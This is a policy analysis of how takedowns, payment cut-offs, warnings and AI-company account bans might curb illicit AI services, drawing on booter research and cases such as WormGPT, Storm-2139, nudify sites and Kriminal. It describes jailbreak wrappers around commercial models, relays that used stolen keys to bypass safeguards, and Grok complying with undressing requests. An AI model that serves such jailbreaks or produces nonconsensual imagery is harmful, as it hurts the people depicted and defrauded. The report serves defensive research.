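Press attention had already changed how WormGPT's creator sold it. The security company SlashNext published its test of WormGPT in July, and by the end of that month posts on WormGPT's Telegram channel were complaining about the coverage and calling the product "uncensored, not blackhat" (blackhat means criminal). The creator said he had blocked requests about ransomware, kidnapping, financial crime and several other subjects. It is doubtful how much he restricted, since posts from his forum account in late July still promised malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

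According to Unit 42, he shut the project down in mid-2023 and blamed the negative publicity. The closure must have come after the Krebs article, which describes the service as still on sale. He had also said he wanted to go back to lawful work, so he resembles the booter staff who left when the risk no longer seemed worth it. Nobody measured where his customers went. By his own count he had only about 200, so even if all of them had given up, the effect on crime would have been small.

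The publicity that drove out WormGPT's original creator also made the name valuable. A commenter on the Krebs article thought the product sold only because of alarmed press coverage. Two years later, other sellers were advertising WormGPT 4, and Unit 42's account does not connect them with the original creator. Their price list includes access to the full source code. If that offer is genuine, some customers could keep running the product after its sellers had gone.

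### Microsoft sues Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a group that resold access to the company's Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group used API keys stolen from paying customers. The group's software, which included a program called de3u and a relay server, sent users' requests to Microsoft's computers and bypassed the safeguards. Users made thousands of harmful images this way, including fake sexual pictures of celebrities.

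Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a federal judge in Virginia allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. The order became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia in Iran, Alan Krysiak in Britain, Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a fifth person, who lives in Illinois, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case.

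Microsoft also sued seven of the group's users, whom it knew only by aliases or by country. Three of them had apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules, and its claim against those three is only that they used stolen access.

The group reacted quickly. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes members speculating about who the unnamed defendants were and posting the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Some suspected members emailed the lawyers, blaming one another. One sender, writing the day after the order became public, offered to identify "Drago", the alias Microsoft attributes to Krysiak. Another said that one of the relay servers had more than 3,500 users. That would make it far larger than WormGPT, but this sender was trying to get rivals into trouble, and the number may include people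 who never paid.

Microsoft calls this reaction evidence of a powerful deterrent. It is good evidence that members were frightened and stopped trusting each other, which could make a small group hard to run. But frightened people may continue under new names, and the messages don't show how many stopped. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later summary of its cases, says the action cut off the group's revenue, but gives no figures for revenue, users or images before or after the action.

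Microsoft could probably produce such a figure, since every request made with a stolen key reached its own servers. It did publish one for a similar business, Storm-1152, a Vietnam-based group that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Its summary says that seizing the group's infrastructure in 2023 cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, but doesn't say how long the drop lasted.

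The complaint gives a more specific reason to doubt that the seizure ended the resale of model access. It describes several copies of the relay software, run by different defendants. Yuen's copy used what appear to be stolen Google keys, while Krysiak's and Tấn's worked with several other companies' models as well as Microsoft's. A reseller who lost Microsoft's service could therefore continue with another company's. Researchers were still finding stolen and resold AI accounts on hacking forums in 2026, so the wider trade did continue.

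In February 2025 Microsoft said it was preparing to refer members of the group to police in the United States and elsewhere. No arrest appears to have been announced since.

### San Francisco sues the nudify sites

Nudify services, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, have many more customers than criminal chatbots and have faced more legal action. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited sites. The suit relies on laws against deepfake, revenge and child pornography, and on California's unfair competition law.

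By June 2025, ten of the most-visited sites were offline or unavailable in California, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). One defendant, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again. Some companies that register and manage web addresses had voluntarily helped take sites down.

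Progress then slowed. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that a total of 11 sites had been shut down "at least in California". A second defendant had settled. The city expected default judgments against three companies that hadn't responded to the lawsuit, and it was still trying to serve another defendant. The city hasn't said how many of the 11 sites closed completely. A site that only blocks Californians remains open to everyone else, and to Californians who disguise their location.

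Several organisations have estimated traffic to nudify sites, but each counted a different set:

| Period | Sites counted | Estimated traffic |
|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | 34 providers | 24 million unique visitors |
| January to June 2024 | The 16 sites San Francisco sued | 33 million visits a month |
| May 2025 | 31 sites | 20.7 million visits |
| October 2025 | 10 leading sites | Just over 10 million visits |
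| December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 sites | 40.1 million unique visitors a month |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | The 10 busiest of those 181 | 54 million visits a month |

The 2024 figure comes from The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*, which reports 200 million visits in six months. The October 2025 figure comes from Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). The other rows come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) and a count by the same institute from the year before. The 2023 estimate originally came from Graphika, a social network analysis company.

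The table can't show whether the market grew or shrank. The institute's 2026 count included face-swap, photo-editing and clothes-changing tools that lacked safeguards, which probably explains why its ten busiest sites had five times as many visits as Indicator's ten. The fall from 33 million to 10 million visits a month doesn't show that the lawsuit worked, because the second figure covers fewer sites and probably different ones.

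Indicator's comparison over time is more useful because it seems to follow the same ten sites. Their traffic rose 4% in the six months to October 2025, during which San Francisco announced its closures. The main address of ClothOff, one of the best-known nudify services, had 1.98 million visits that October, more than double its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

If ClothOff is one of the ten, visits to the other nine probably fell by around 7% overall, because ClothOff gained about a million visits while the whole group gained about 400,000, or 4%. Customers may have moved to a well-known service that was still running, much as booter customers did after the December 2018 seizures. The comparison may also understate the effect of the lawsuit, because a list of leading sites in October 2025 leaves out any that had closed by then.

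Britain's age-check rule had even less visible effect. Since 25 July 2025, websites that show pornography have had to verify that British visitors are adults. On 1 April 2026, the institute found 163 nudify sites that it could open from Britain, and only two of them verified visitors' ages. Another 61 asked visitors to click a button saying they were 18. Britain's ban on supplying these tools came into force three months after that count, and no comparable count has appeared since.

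### Adverts and app stores

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued a company behind a network of nudify services and announced new enforcement measures, according to Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps*. Nobody has published traffic figures for that network from before and after the lawsuit, but there is some evidence about the adverts.

Indicator found that Meta ran at least 9,156 adverts for 11 nudify tools between 10 September and early December 2025. That was more than a third of the roughly 25,000 that Indicator found that year, in about a quarter of the time. The number depends on how hard Indicator looked, so it doesn't prove that advertising increased, but Meta's measures clearly didn't stop the adverts.

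Even a complete advertising ban might have little immediate effect on traffic. The institute broke down 161 million visits to its ten busiest sites by how people arrived:

| How visitors arrived | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Directly, for example by typing the address | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display adverts | 2.7% |

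Adverts probably matter more than these percentages suggest, since someone who discovers a site through an advert may return directly many times. However, unpaid search results bring nine times as many visits as display adverts, and articles ranking the "best" undressing apps appeared near the top of the results on every search engine the institute tested. YouTube was the largest social media source, with 1.8 million visits in three months, although its rules forbid links to sexually explicit sites.

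Apple and Google also sell nudify apps through their app stores. The institute easily found such apps in both stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer brought them up. It concluded that the companies had acted, but on 17 July Chiu sent them letters naming 13 face-swapping and nudify apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) reports that he gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers. There is no published count from after the deadline.

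### Payment and other suppliers

In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay to refuse sellers of fake nudes and actively look for them, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Early in 2026, Square still appeared on 39 of the 181 sites in the paper's sample, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20. The paper didn't check whether those payment options worked, and a site can display a familiar logo just to look trustworthy.

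The institute followed the payment process on 28 of the sites and found that many card payments went through a cryptocurrency company. The customer sees an ordinary card form, but the site receives cryptocurrency, so the card company may never learn what the customer bought. At least four of the 28 sites also accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that customers can buy through Apple or Google.

One nudify site accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and recruited people to collect money for it through their personal accounts on apps such as Venmo, Cash App and Revolut. Its recruitment form promised these "dealers" $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Payment companies' rules therefore seem to have made collecting money more expensive and troublesome for this seller than it would be with an ordinary merchant account. But the site still had over a million visitors a month, and nobody has published figures for nudify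 revenue before and after a payment cut-off.

Most other suppliers had continued to serve the sites. In December 2025, customers could sign in to six of Indicator's ten sites with a Google account, and five of the ten used Cloudflare. In July 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis had concluded in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that the industry as a whole had adapted to legal action and moderation. That seems right, although the suppliers' partial efforts did not test the industry severely.

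### Grok stops undressing people

The clearest fall in demand came after an AI company changed its own product. Around the end of December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs the women had posted. After an international outcry, X limited image editing to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing edits on 14 January.

The institute found more than 428,000 posts from between 1 November and 1 April that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most dated from the two weeks or so up to 11 January, which implies over 100,000 a week. The number fell to about 33,000 in February, or 8,000 a week, and to about 15,000 in March. Grok also appeared to have stopped complying.

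The restrictions probably caused much of this fall of more than 90% in requests, because people have little reason to keep asking a chatbot that refuses. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, since the requests peaked along with the news coverage and many users may have been joining a craze that was bound to fade. The institute counted only public requests on X, so it could not see whether the same people moved to a nudify site. Images that Grok had made in December were still on X in late March.

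### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai is a lawful website where people share image models and adapters, which are small files that let a model draw a particular person or style. It also generates images for customers, who pay in a site currency called Buzz. Payment companies had more influence over Civitai than over the nudify sites, because Civitai wanted to remain a conventional business.

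Civitai first tried to satisfy its payment processors with limited changes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and stopped creators earning money from content based on real people. This wasn't enough to keep its card processor. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told customers they would soon be unable to buy Buzz or start memberships by card, and encouraged them to pay for a year in advance. The processor left on 22 May, a day early. Civitai promised cryptocurrency and bank payments within a week and said cards would return the following month.

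On the day the processor left, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) said that this was a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies, and gave a deadline of that week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site also cited new laws. The Take It Down Act had become law three days earlier, so payment pressure may not have been the only cause.

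Civitai's ban covered a large part of its catalogue. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 files on the site before the ban and found that 33,804 of them, or 15%, were adapters made to imitate real people. No measure against booters removed so much from a single supplier at once. The ban also removed a lot of harmless material because it applied regardless of how people used a model.

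Users organised on Discord to save the models before they disappeared. They started earlier in May, after Civitai indicated that pressure from payment companies would force it to change its content rules, and stepped up the effort once Civitai announced the ban. They uploaded more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, or about 15% of the number in the survey. The share that remained available was probably higher, since people may have kept other copies privately or posted them elsewhere. Volunteers also had good reason to save the most popular models first.

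Nobody appears to have measured how the ban affected downloads or the number of fake images people made. Newcomers probably found it harder to get a ready-made model of a particular person, because the main catalogue was gone. But people who had already downloaded a model could still use it, and anyone with a handful of photographs and some patience could make a new adapter.

Civitai survived by dividing its business. In an October notice, Civitai (2025) announced that Civitai Green, its site for non-sexual images, would operate separately and take card payments. The main site would stay "freedom-first" and keep generating sexual images for a different type of Buzz. The payment companies had thus got Civitai to remove content depicting real people, but sexual content in general remained available and was only less convenient to pay for.

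### Did users move when MrDeepfakes closed?

MrDeepfakes, a leading website for sharing fake sexual images and videos of real people, closed permanently on 5 May 2025. It said a critical service provider had withdrawn. The site mainly distributed images and didn't sell access to a model, but the most detailed study of displacement in this area is about its closure.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined three other sites: 4chan and two that they call Website A and Website B. They asked whether activity in the sections for fake images rose above what they would have expected. Their expected level comes from a synthetic control, a weighted average of sections on the same site that don't specialise in fakes:

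extra posts in week *t* = actual posts − (*w*₁ × posts in section 1 + *w*₂ × posts in section 2 + …)

The weights are positive or zero and add up to 1. The researchers chose them so that the weighted average followed the fake-image section as closely as possible before the intervention. To judge whether a gap was unusual, they repeated the analysis treating each ordinary section in turn as the affected one, and ranked the results. Rank 1 means that the fake-image section departed further from its expected path than any other section did, relative to how closely each section had matched its expected path before the intervention.

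| Section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | New contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
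| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the intervention moved activity to other sites without reducing it. By "intervention" they mean both the closure and the House of Representatives' vote on the Take It Down Act a week earlier, whose effects they can't separate. Their conclusion that the intervention didn't reduce activity is well supported. Activity in most of the sections they studied grew for months, and in a manual check of 1,000 threads on 4chan's request board, 86% were requests for fake sexual images.

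The evidence that these posts came from former MrDeepfakes users is much weaker. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. The extra posts on Website A alone were more than five times that number. Even if MrDeepfakes was much busier by the end, its users could hardly account for most of the growth.

Timing is another problem. Activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, about seven weeks before the closure. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April. Civitai's ban also took effect that May and may have led some people to request images on 4chan that they could no longer easily make themselves. In addition, the 4chan result can't reach the usual 5% significance threshold because there are only ten sections to rank.

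AI image tools were also improving quickly in 2025. That would increase posting in AI sections but not in sections for conventional pornography, and the difference would appear in the synthetic control estimate as an effect of the intervention. The two Website B sections not defined by AI showed no significant change, which fits this explanation, although users could also have stopped applying those labels. The closure may well have moved some people to other sites, but better tools probably account for more of the increase.

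### Seizures in 2026

American authorities have started to seize deepfake websites much as they seize booters. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized sites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Those sites distributed images, so the seizures did not directly affect the tools used to make the images.

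A New York case came closer to targeting the supply of tools. In September the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 domains that hosted AI-generated videos of more than 1,200 people. *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports that the sites also let users create sexual images from the faces and bodies of real people. Bragg declined to say whether arrests or charges would follow. His office also withheld the sites' names, so outside researchers can't compare their traffic before and after the seizure or check whether they have reopened.

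As of early December 2026, police don't appear to have announced a seizure or arrest aimed at a chatbot sold for cybercrime. The closest case is RedVDS, which rented cheap virtual computers to fraudsters who also used AI to choose targets and impersonate people. Microsoft and police in several countries shut it down in January 2026. Microsoft links the service to about $70 million in reported American losses since March 2025, but it has published no figure for fraud after the shutdown.

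## Which measures against booters would work on illicit model services?

Most measures that police and companies have tried against booters would probably work less well against illicit model services. The main exception is having a supplier cut off the service. When a service runs on an AI company's model, that company receives every request and can close the account, which leaves the seller with nothing to sell until they find another model. This gives the company more power over the seller than even PayPal had over booters. But no AI company can do this to a seller who hosts an open-weight model.

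No published study has measured how any of these measures affects the use of criminal chatbots, so any verdict is an inference from the booter results and from what each type of service depends on.

### Three tests for each measure

A measure is likely to work if it removes something the service needs and can't quickly replace. It also helps if customers are unskilled and easily put off, so they give up instead of looking for a substitute. Whoever acts also needs a legal basis, which can be a criminal law or just a contract the seller has broken.

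Booters were vulnerable because most of their customers were young gamers who couldn't launch an attack themselves, and because selling attacks was illegal. But a booter's website was easy to replace, which helps explain why seizures reduced attacks for only a few weeks.

The table applies the tests to thin-layer services, which add a jailbreak to an AI company's model, and to the three other types:

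| Measure | Thin layer | Resold access | Hosted open-weight model | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website seizure | Weak: the seller can reopen elsewhere with the same model account | Weak: many sales happen in private messages | Moderate if police take the server; weak if they take only the domain, because the model keeps running | Weak: a new sales page costs almost nothing |
| Closing advertising channels | Moderate: beginners have to find the service | Weak: buyers look for discounts, and sellers advertise in many places | Moderate for services in search results and AI directories; weak on criminal forums | Strong: the business is little more than advertising |
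| Warnings | Moderate for curious people; weak for committed criminals | Moderate: some buyers don't realise that the access may be stolen | Weak for text, because using the service is usually legal; moderate for fake nudes in Britain, where making them is a crime | Moderate: buyers don't want to lose their money |
| Payment cut-off | Weak: most sellers already take cryptocurrency | Weak: buyers accept cryptocurrency in return for a discount | Moderate for sites that take cards; weak for the rest | Weak: sellers prefer payments that buyers can't reverse |
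| Prosecution | Weak to moderate: prosecutors must prove what the seller knew or intended | Moderate: selling stolen keys is clearly illegal, but sellers are often abroad | Weak, unless the seller promotes crime or supplies illegal images | Weak: cheated buyers rarely complain to police |
| Cut-off by the AI company | Strong: the service stops until the seller finds another account or model | Moderate: the company can revoke keys, but thieves keep supplying new ones | None: no AI company handles the requests | Usually none: there is often no model to cut off |

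### Seizures and advertising bans

Seizing the website of Kriminal, which costs $12.99 to $99 a month, would not shut down the AI models behind it. The security company ThreatDown read the website's code and found that Kriminal's operators rent almost everything they sell. According to ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, most answers come from xAI's Grok, and other models are available through a company called OpenRouter. Google Cloud hosts the site, and NowPayments handles its cryptocurrency payments.

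Seizing Kriminal's domain would take away its address and order page but leave all these accounts open. The operators could probably bring the site back elsewhere within a day or so, as many booter operators did. Rivals could also absorb its customers more easily than small booters could absorb new ones, because a thin-layer seller can buy more capacity from the AI company.

A seizure would be more useful if police also took the server, which might hold conversations and payment records that show what the seller knew. Prosecutors need such evidence more in a case against an illicit model service than in a booter case.

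Whether an advertising ban works depends on who owns the channel. The FBI could frighten the owner of HackForums with one phone call. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Luciferus, another uncensored chatbot, appeared in August 2026 on a forum called Exploit. The owners of a forum where people openly sell such products are less likely to cooperate.

Lawful companies control some of the other channels. Lin and colleagues found the 52 websites running uncensored models by searching seven directories of AI tools, and Kriminal appears in Google's results. Directories and search engines can remove such listings under their own rules. Existing customers would still know the address, but the services could lose many new customers, since unpaid search results bring a quarter of the visits to the busiest nudify sites.

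Press coverage also gives these services free advertising, as seems to have happened with WormGPT. Security companies and journalists could describe how a product works without naming it. Leaving out the name would make it harder for other researchers to check the findings, so the companies and journalists might share it with them privately.

### Payments and prosecutions

Payment companies would have the most effect on image generators and other hosted services that still take cards. Most criminal chatbots have already switched to cryptocurrency, as booters did under pressure from PayPal. NowPayments could refuse to serve Kriminal, but Kriminal's operators could use a competitor or take cryptocurrency directly.

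The payments a seller makes may be easier to block than the ones they receive, because a thin-layer service has to keep buying credit from an AI company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of Claude, describes resellers who open accounts with fake or stolen credit cards. Stricter card checks at AI companies would probably raise these resellers' costs.

Prosecutors would find thin-layer sellers harder to charge than sellers of stolen access. ThreatDown says Kriminal's engineers stated their criminal intent in the code, but the labels it quotes don't show intent that clearly. One persona's label, "exploit research · reverse engineering · offensive code", could also describe a tool for security testers. The fact that the operators advertised on a cybercrime network would be better evidence of intent.

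Other sellers are more careful. Trend Micro reports that Xanthorox's creator publicly forbids phishing and says the product is for ethical hacking, much as booter operators claim to offer stress tests. Arrests and sentences had no consistent effect on DDoS attacks, so prosecution would probably be most useful for keeping a seller from reopening after another measure has closed the service.

Developers of open-weight models can use civil law against some hosts. Lin and colleagues found that people were breaking the licence of at least 25.5% of the uncensored models behind the applications they studied. A developer could use the licence to demand that a website stop using its model, but would first have to find the website's owner.

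### Who would a warning deter?

Warnings are most likely to work on people looking for an uncensored chatbot for the first time. The British search adverts that Collier and colleagues studied probably deterred some newcomers to booters, and police could use similar adverts to reach people who search for a service like Kriminal.

Many of Kriminal's users may just be curious. The site claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages each. Todd cautions in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that nobody has verified these numbers. If they are false, they are probably too high, since a seller wants the service to look popular.

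The adverts would need different wording, because using an uncensored chatbot is usually legal. Police could say that using one for fraud or hacking is a crime, or warn buyers that some sellers take the money and supply nothing. Anthropic describes a more harmful fraud, in which a group sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' log-ins. First-time buyers might worry more about being cheated than about being arrested, though nobody appears to have tested this.

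Such a warning might also deter people who buy resold access. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes sellers offering discounts of 70% to 90%, sometimes on professional-looking websites. One of these services, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users. Some buyers may not realise at first that they are breaking the AI company's terms. Buyers who think they have found a bargain have less reason to persist after a warning than those who want to commit a crime.

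Established fraudsters would be much harder to put off. They already know that fraud is illegal, they can get a seller's address from contacts or Telegram, and they expect to earn money from what they buy. A warning about dishonest sellers might only make them choose more carefully.

Even a successful warning would probably prevent less harm than warnings did with booters, because many curious chatbot users would give up on their own before harming anyone.

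### How an AI company cuts off a service

The company first has to notice that an account belongs to a reseller. One sign is that the account serves many unrelated people. Anthropic found one that had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days on behalf of more than a dozen customers. Its operator logged in through proxies that a group of banned accounts had also used. Other signs are disposable email addresses and, as ThreatDown found in Kriminal, an identical block of instructions in every request.

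Closing accounts one at a time achieves little if the seller has hundreds. Anthropic therefore tries to trace related accounts to one organisation and act against them together. It can also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale, and it bans those who don't. When OpenAI acted against scammers in Cambodia, it banned accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

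Stolen keys need a different response, because the account belongs to a real customer. The AI company or the owner can revoke the key, which disables every copy, and the owner then creates a new one. Kirk recommends that owners also cap each key's usage and allow requests only from their own internet addresses. Revocation won't help for long if the thief's malware is still on the owner's computer. Anthropic describes malware that kept collecting new log-ins after victims had reset the old ones.

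Investigators could also trace a service back to its account, as researchers did with booters' PayPal accounts in 2014. For example, they could buy access to a chatbot, send a harmless but unusual sentence through it and ask likely AI companies to search their records for that sentence. This might identify the account quickly, but only if the company keeps records of what customers send.

### What the companies' reports show

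Three chatbots stopped working when OpenAI retired the old models behind them, but deliberate cut-offs have been less effective. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second group. Alibaba has far more money than a chatbot seller, but some of the same accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so small sellers may be able to rent access from similar networks.

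Stolen keys can stay in use for weeks. Anthropic reports that members of an extortion group used one victim's key for roughly three weeks, and that a hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. By comparison, booters' PayPal accounts lasted only a few days once PayPal was looking for them. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so keys it revoked within hours are probably missing from its report.

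Replacement accounts are also plentiful. Kirk's team examined stolen data from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of valid log-in tokens for technology and AI companies. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free chatbot access into an API for other programs. Developers created 93% of them in 2026, and about a fifth of the access routes could choose or rotate between accounts. Most users of this software probably only want free AI, but a criminal seller could use it too.

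AI companies' terms usually give them grounds to act. Hou and colleagues found that 58 of the 62 services whose terms they could check banned at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access, account sharing or resale. It is less clear how vigorously companies enforce these terms. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a Grok-based tool posted on a criminal forum in February 2025. Eighteen months later, ThreatDown found that another criminal tool, Kriminal, relied on Grok. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) notes that xAI's rules ban jailbreaking and the resale of Grok's answers, but that it was not publicly known whether xAI had closed Kriminal's accounts.

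xAI alone could stop most of Kriminal's product, because the site's code describes Grok as the main engine for every chat. ThreatDown therefore seems too pessimistic in arguing that a takedown would require a dozen separate complaints because each supplier sees only part of the business. The bigger problem is that the operators already use OpenRouter and could switch to one of the models it offers, so a lasting cut-off would probably need several AI companies to act together.

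Model providers may be unable to act against Luciferus at all. Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that the service runs on a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. If the seller hosts its own copy of the model, Alibaba can't stop the service by revoking a key or closing an account.

### The cost to lawful customers

Wrongful bans are the most obvious drawback. Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of appeals and one in 850 bans. The true error rate is probably higher, because some lawful customers will have given up without appealing and Anthropic may have wrongly rejected others' appeals. But many of the accounts were presumably fakes whose owners opened new ones.

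Banning whole organisations makes each mistaken ban more harmful. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an unverified complaint posted online, a customer who had used Claude for agricultural work says their company's administrators could no longer see its usage or bills. They didn't know what they had done wrong, so they couldn't avoid doing it again. A warning and a quick human review would reduce this harm, but would also give resellers time to move.

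Identity checks exclude some people who have done nothing criminal, including those who lack suitable documents or live in countries the company doesn't serve. When Anthropic reviewed a month of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Checks also don't stop every criminal. Anthropic describes one group that used automation to complete identity checks on other companies' websites and stored the verified accounts for later use.

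Investigating misuse also reduces customers' privacy, because a company has to keep some record of what they do. A reasonable compromise would be to check account patterns first and read conversations only when those patterns suggest resale. Companies could likewise limit identity checks to customers who send many requests or show signs of resale.

### Measuring the effect without honeypots

Honeypots cannot count misuse of a chatbot, because the answers go straight from the service to the customer. If the service runs on a commercial model, the AI company may have a record of the misuse, but if the seller hosts the model, there may be no record that anyone else can see. Evaluators will have to combine several partial counts, as booter researchers did.

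These could be recorded every week, before and after an intervention:

| Indicator | What to record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits | Estimated visits to every known service, and logged visits to seized addresses | Customers who connect by API may never open the website |
| Sellers' own totals | The users and messages that each site claims | Sellers can invent them |
| Prices | The price of the same plan in the same place, and of stolen accounts | The advertised price may not be what people pay |
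| Availability | Whether a test account gets an answer, and how long interruptions last | Sellers may refuse to serve researchers |
| Chat channels | Members, messages and the number of people posting | Journalists, researchers and police also join |
| AI companies' abuse counts | Accounts and requests traced to illicit services | Each company covers only its own models, and better detection can look like more misuse |
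| Decoy services | New visitors and the kinds of help they request | Requests measure interest, not harm |

Anyone tracking prices needs to note where each one was listed. Luciferus cost $35, $55 or $75 a month in its forum advert, but $22, $34.75 or $47.14 on its website, about 37% less at every level. Someone who took the first price from the forum and the second from the website would record a large fall even if neither price had changed.

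Price changes are also hard to interpret without a measure of use. A seizure that removes sellers should raise prices, while a warning that deters customers should lower them. If both happened together, prices might not change even though use had fallen.

Test purchases would show whether a service still works, but sellers can be suspicious. When Lin and colleagues asked what a chatbot called DarkBERT could do, its seller became alarmed and refused to deal with them. Researchers should therefore open test accounts well before an intervention and expect to lose some.

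AI companies' published ban totals are a poor measure of misuse. Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 and 690,000 for the following six months (Anthropic, 2025), before the number rose to 1.45 million. Changes in detection could explain much of that swing. The totals also mix criminals with people who broke other rules. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it includes only cases with enough detail to study.

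A more useful count would cover only the requests a company traces to illicit services. The company could keep running its old detection method alongside each new one so the numbers stay comparable. It could also let outside researchers check the method without publishing details that would help sellers avoid it.

The closest substitute for a honeypot would be a decoy chatbot that records what visitors ask for and replies with a warning. It could measure demand even if most real services hosted their own models. Vu and colleagues note that police-run sites can raise concerns about entrapment, and that search engines may reject adverts for deceptive sites. A decoy would also collect private conversations, so police would need strict rules about what to keep.

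Small numbers will make modest effects hard to detect. If a service gains an average of 100 customers a week, chance alone will usually move the weekly figure between about 80 and 120. A 10% fall would be undetectable in one week and only just detectable if ten weeks were compared with the ten before. Real numbers vary more than this, and some services are much smaller. Evaluators should combine data from many services, including those that close, and choose which dates to compare before looking at the results. They should also collect at least a year of data from before the measure and avoid judging its effect over Christmas.

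AI companies could run better experiments than booter researchers could, because they can treat similar users differently at the same time. For example, a company could show a legal warning to a random half of the people whose requests it refuses, then compare how many in each half try again. It could test identity checks the same way on accounts with only weak signs of resale. But a user who stops asking may have given up or moved to another model, and the company can't tell which from its own records.

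## How many customers would simply move to another model?

No published study has measured how many customers of a closed AI service move to another model. Most committed criminals probably would, because open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, can now do nearly everything that criminal chatbots offer. Casual customers are more likely to give up, since running a model still takes some effort or money.

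Booters never had to compete with a free download that could replace the whole service, as illicit chatbots do. A customer whose booter closes still has no attack server or list of reflecting machines, so the only easy option is another booter. If police shut down every chatbot seller, customers could still download a model for free.

### A simple calculation

The effect of closing a service depends on three numbers:

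net reduction in harm = *s* × (1 − *d* × *h*)

Here *s* is the share of harmful use that the measure stops at first, *d* is the share of the affected users who move to a substitute, and *h* is how harmful the substitute is compared with the original. If the two are equally harmful, *h* is 1.

Suppose customers make 1,000 harmful requests a month and a measure stops 800 of them, so *s* is 0.8. If 60% of those customers move to an equally harmful model, 480 requests come back and the net reduction is 32%. If 90% move, 720 come back and the net reduction is only 8%. The table keeps *s* at 0.8 and varies the other two:

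| | *d* = 0.3 | *d* = 0.6 | *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.5 | 68% | 56% | 44% |
| *h* = 0.9 | 58% | 37% | 15% |
| *h* = 1 | 56% | 32% | 8% |
| *h* = 1.2 | 51% | 22% | −6% |

These are illustrations, not estimates, and 0.8 is an optimistic value for *s*. The negative figure means harm increases, which can happen if customers move to a better model than the one they lost. The percentages for booter seizures already account for customers who moved, so they are not values of *s*.

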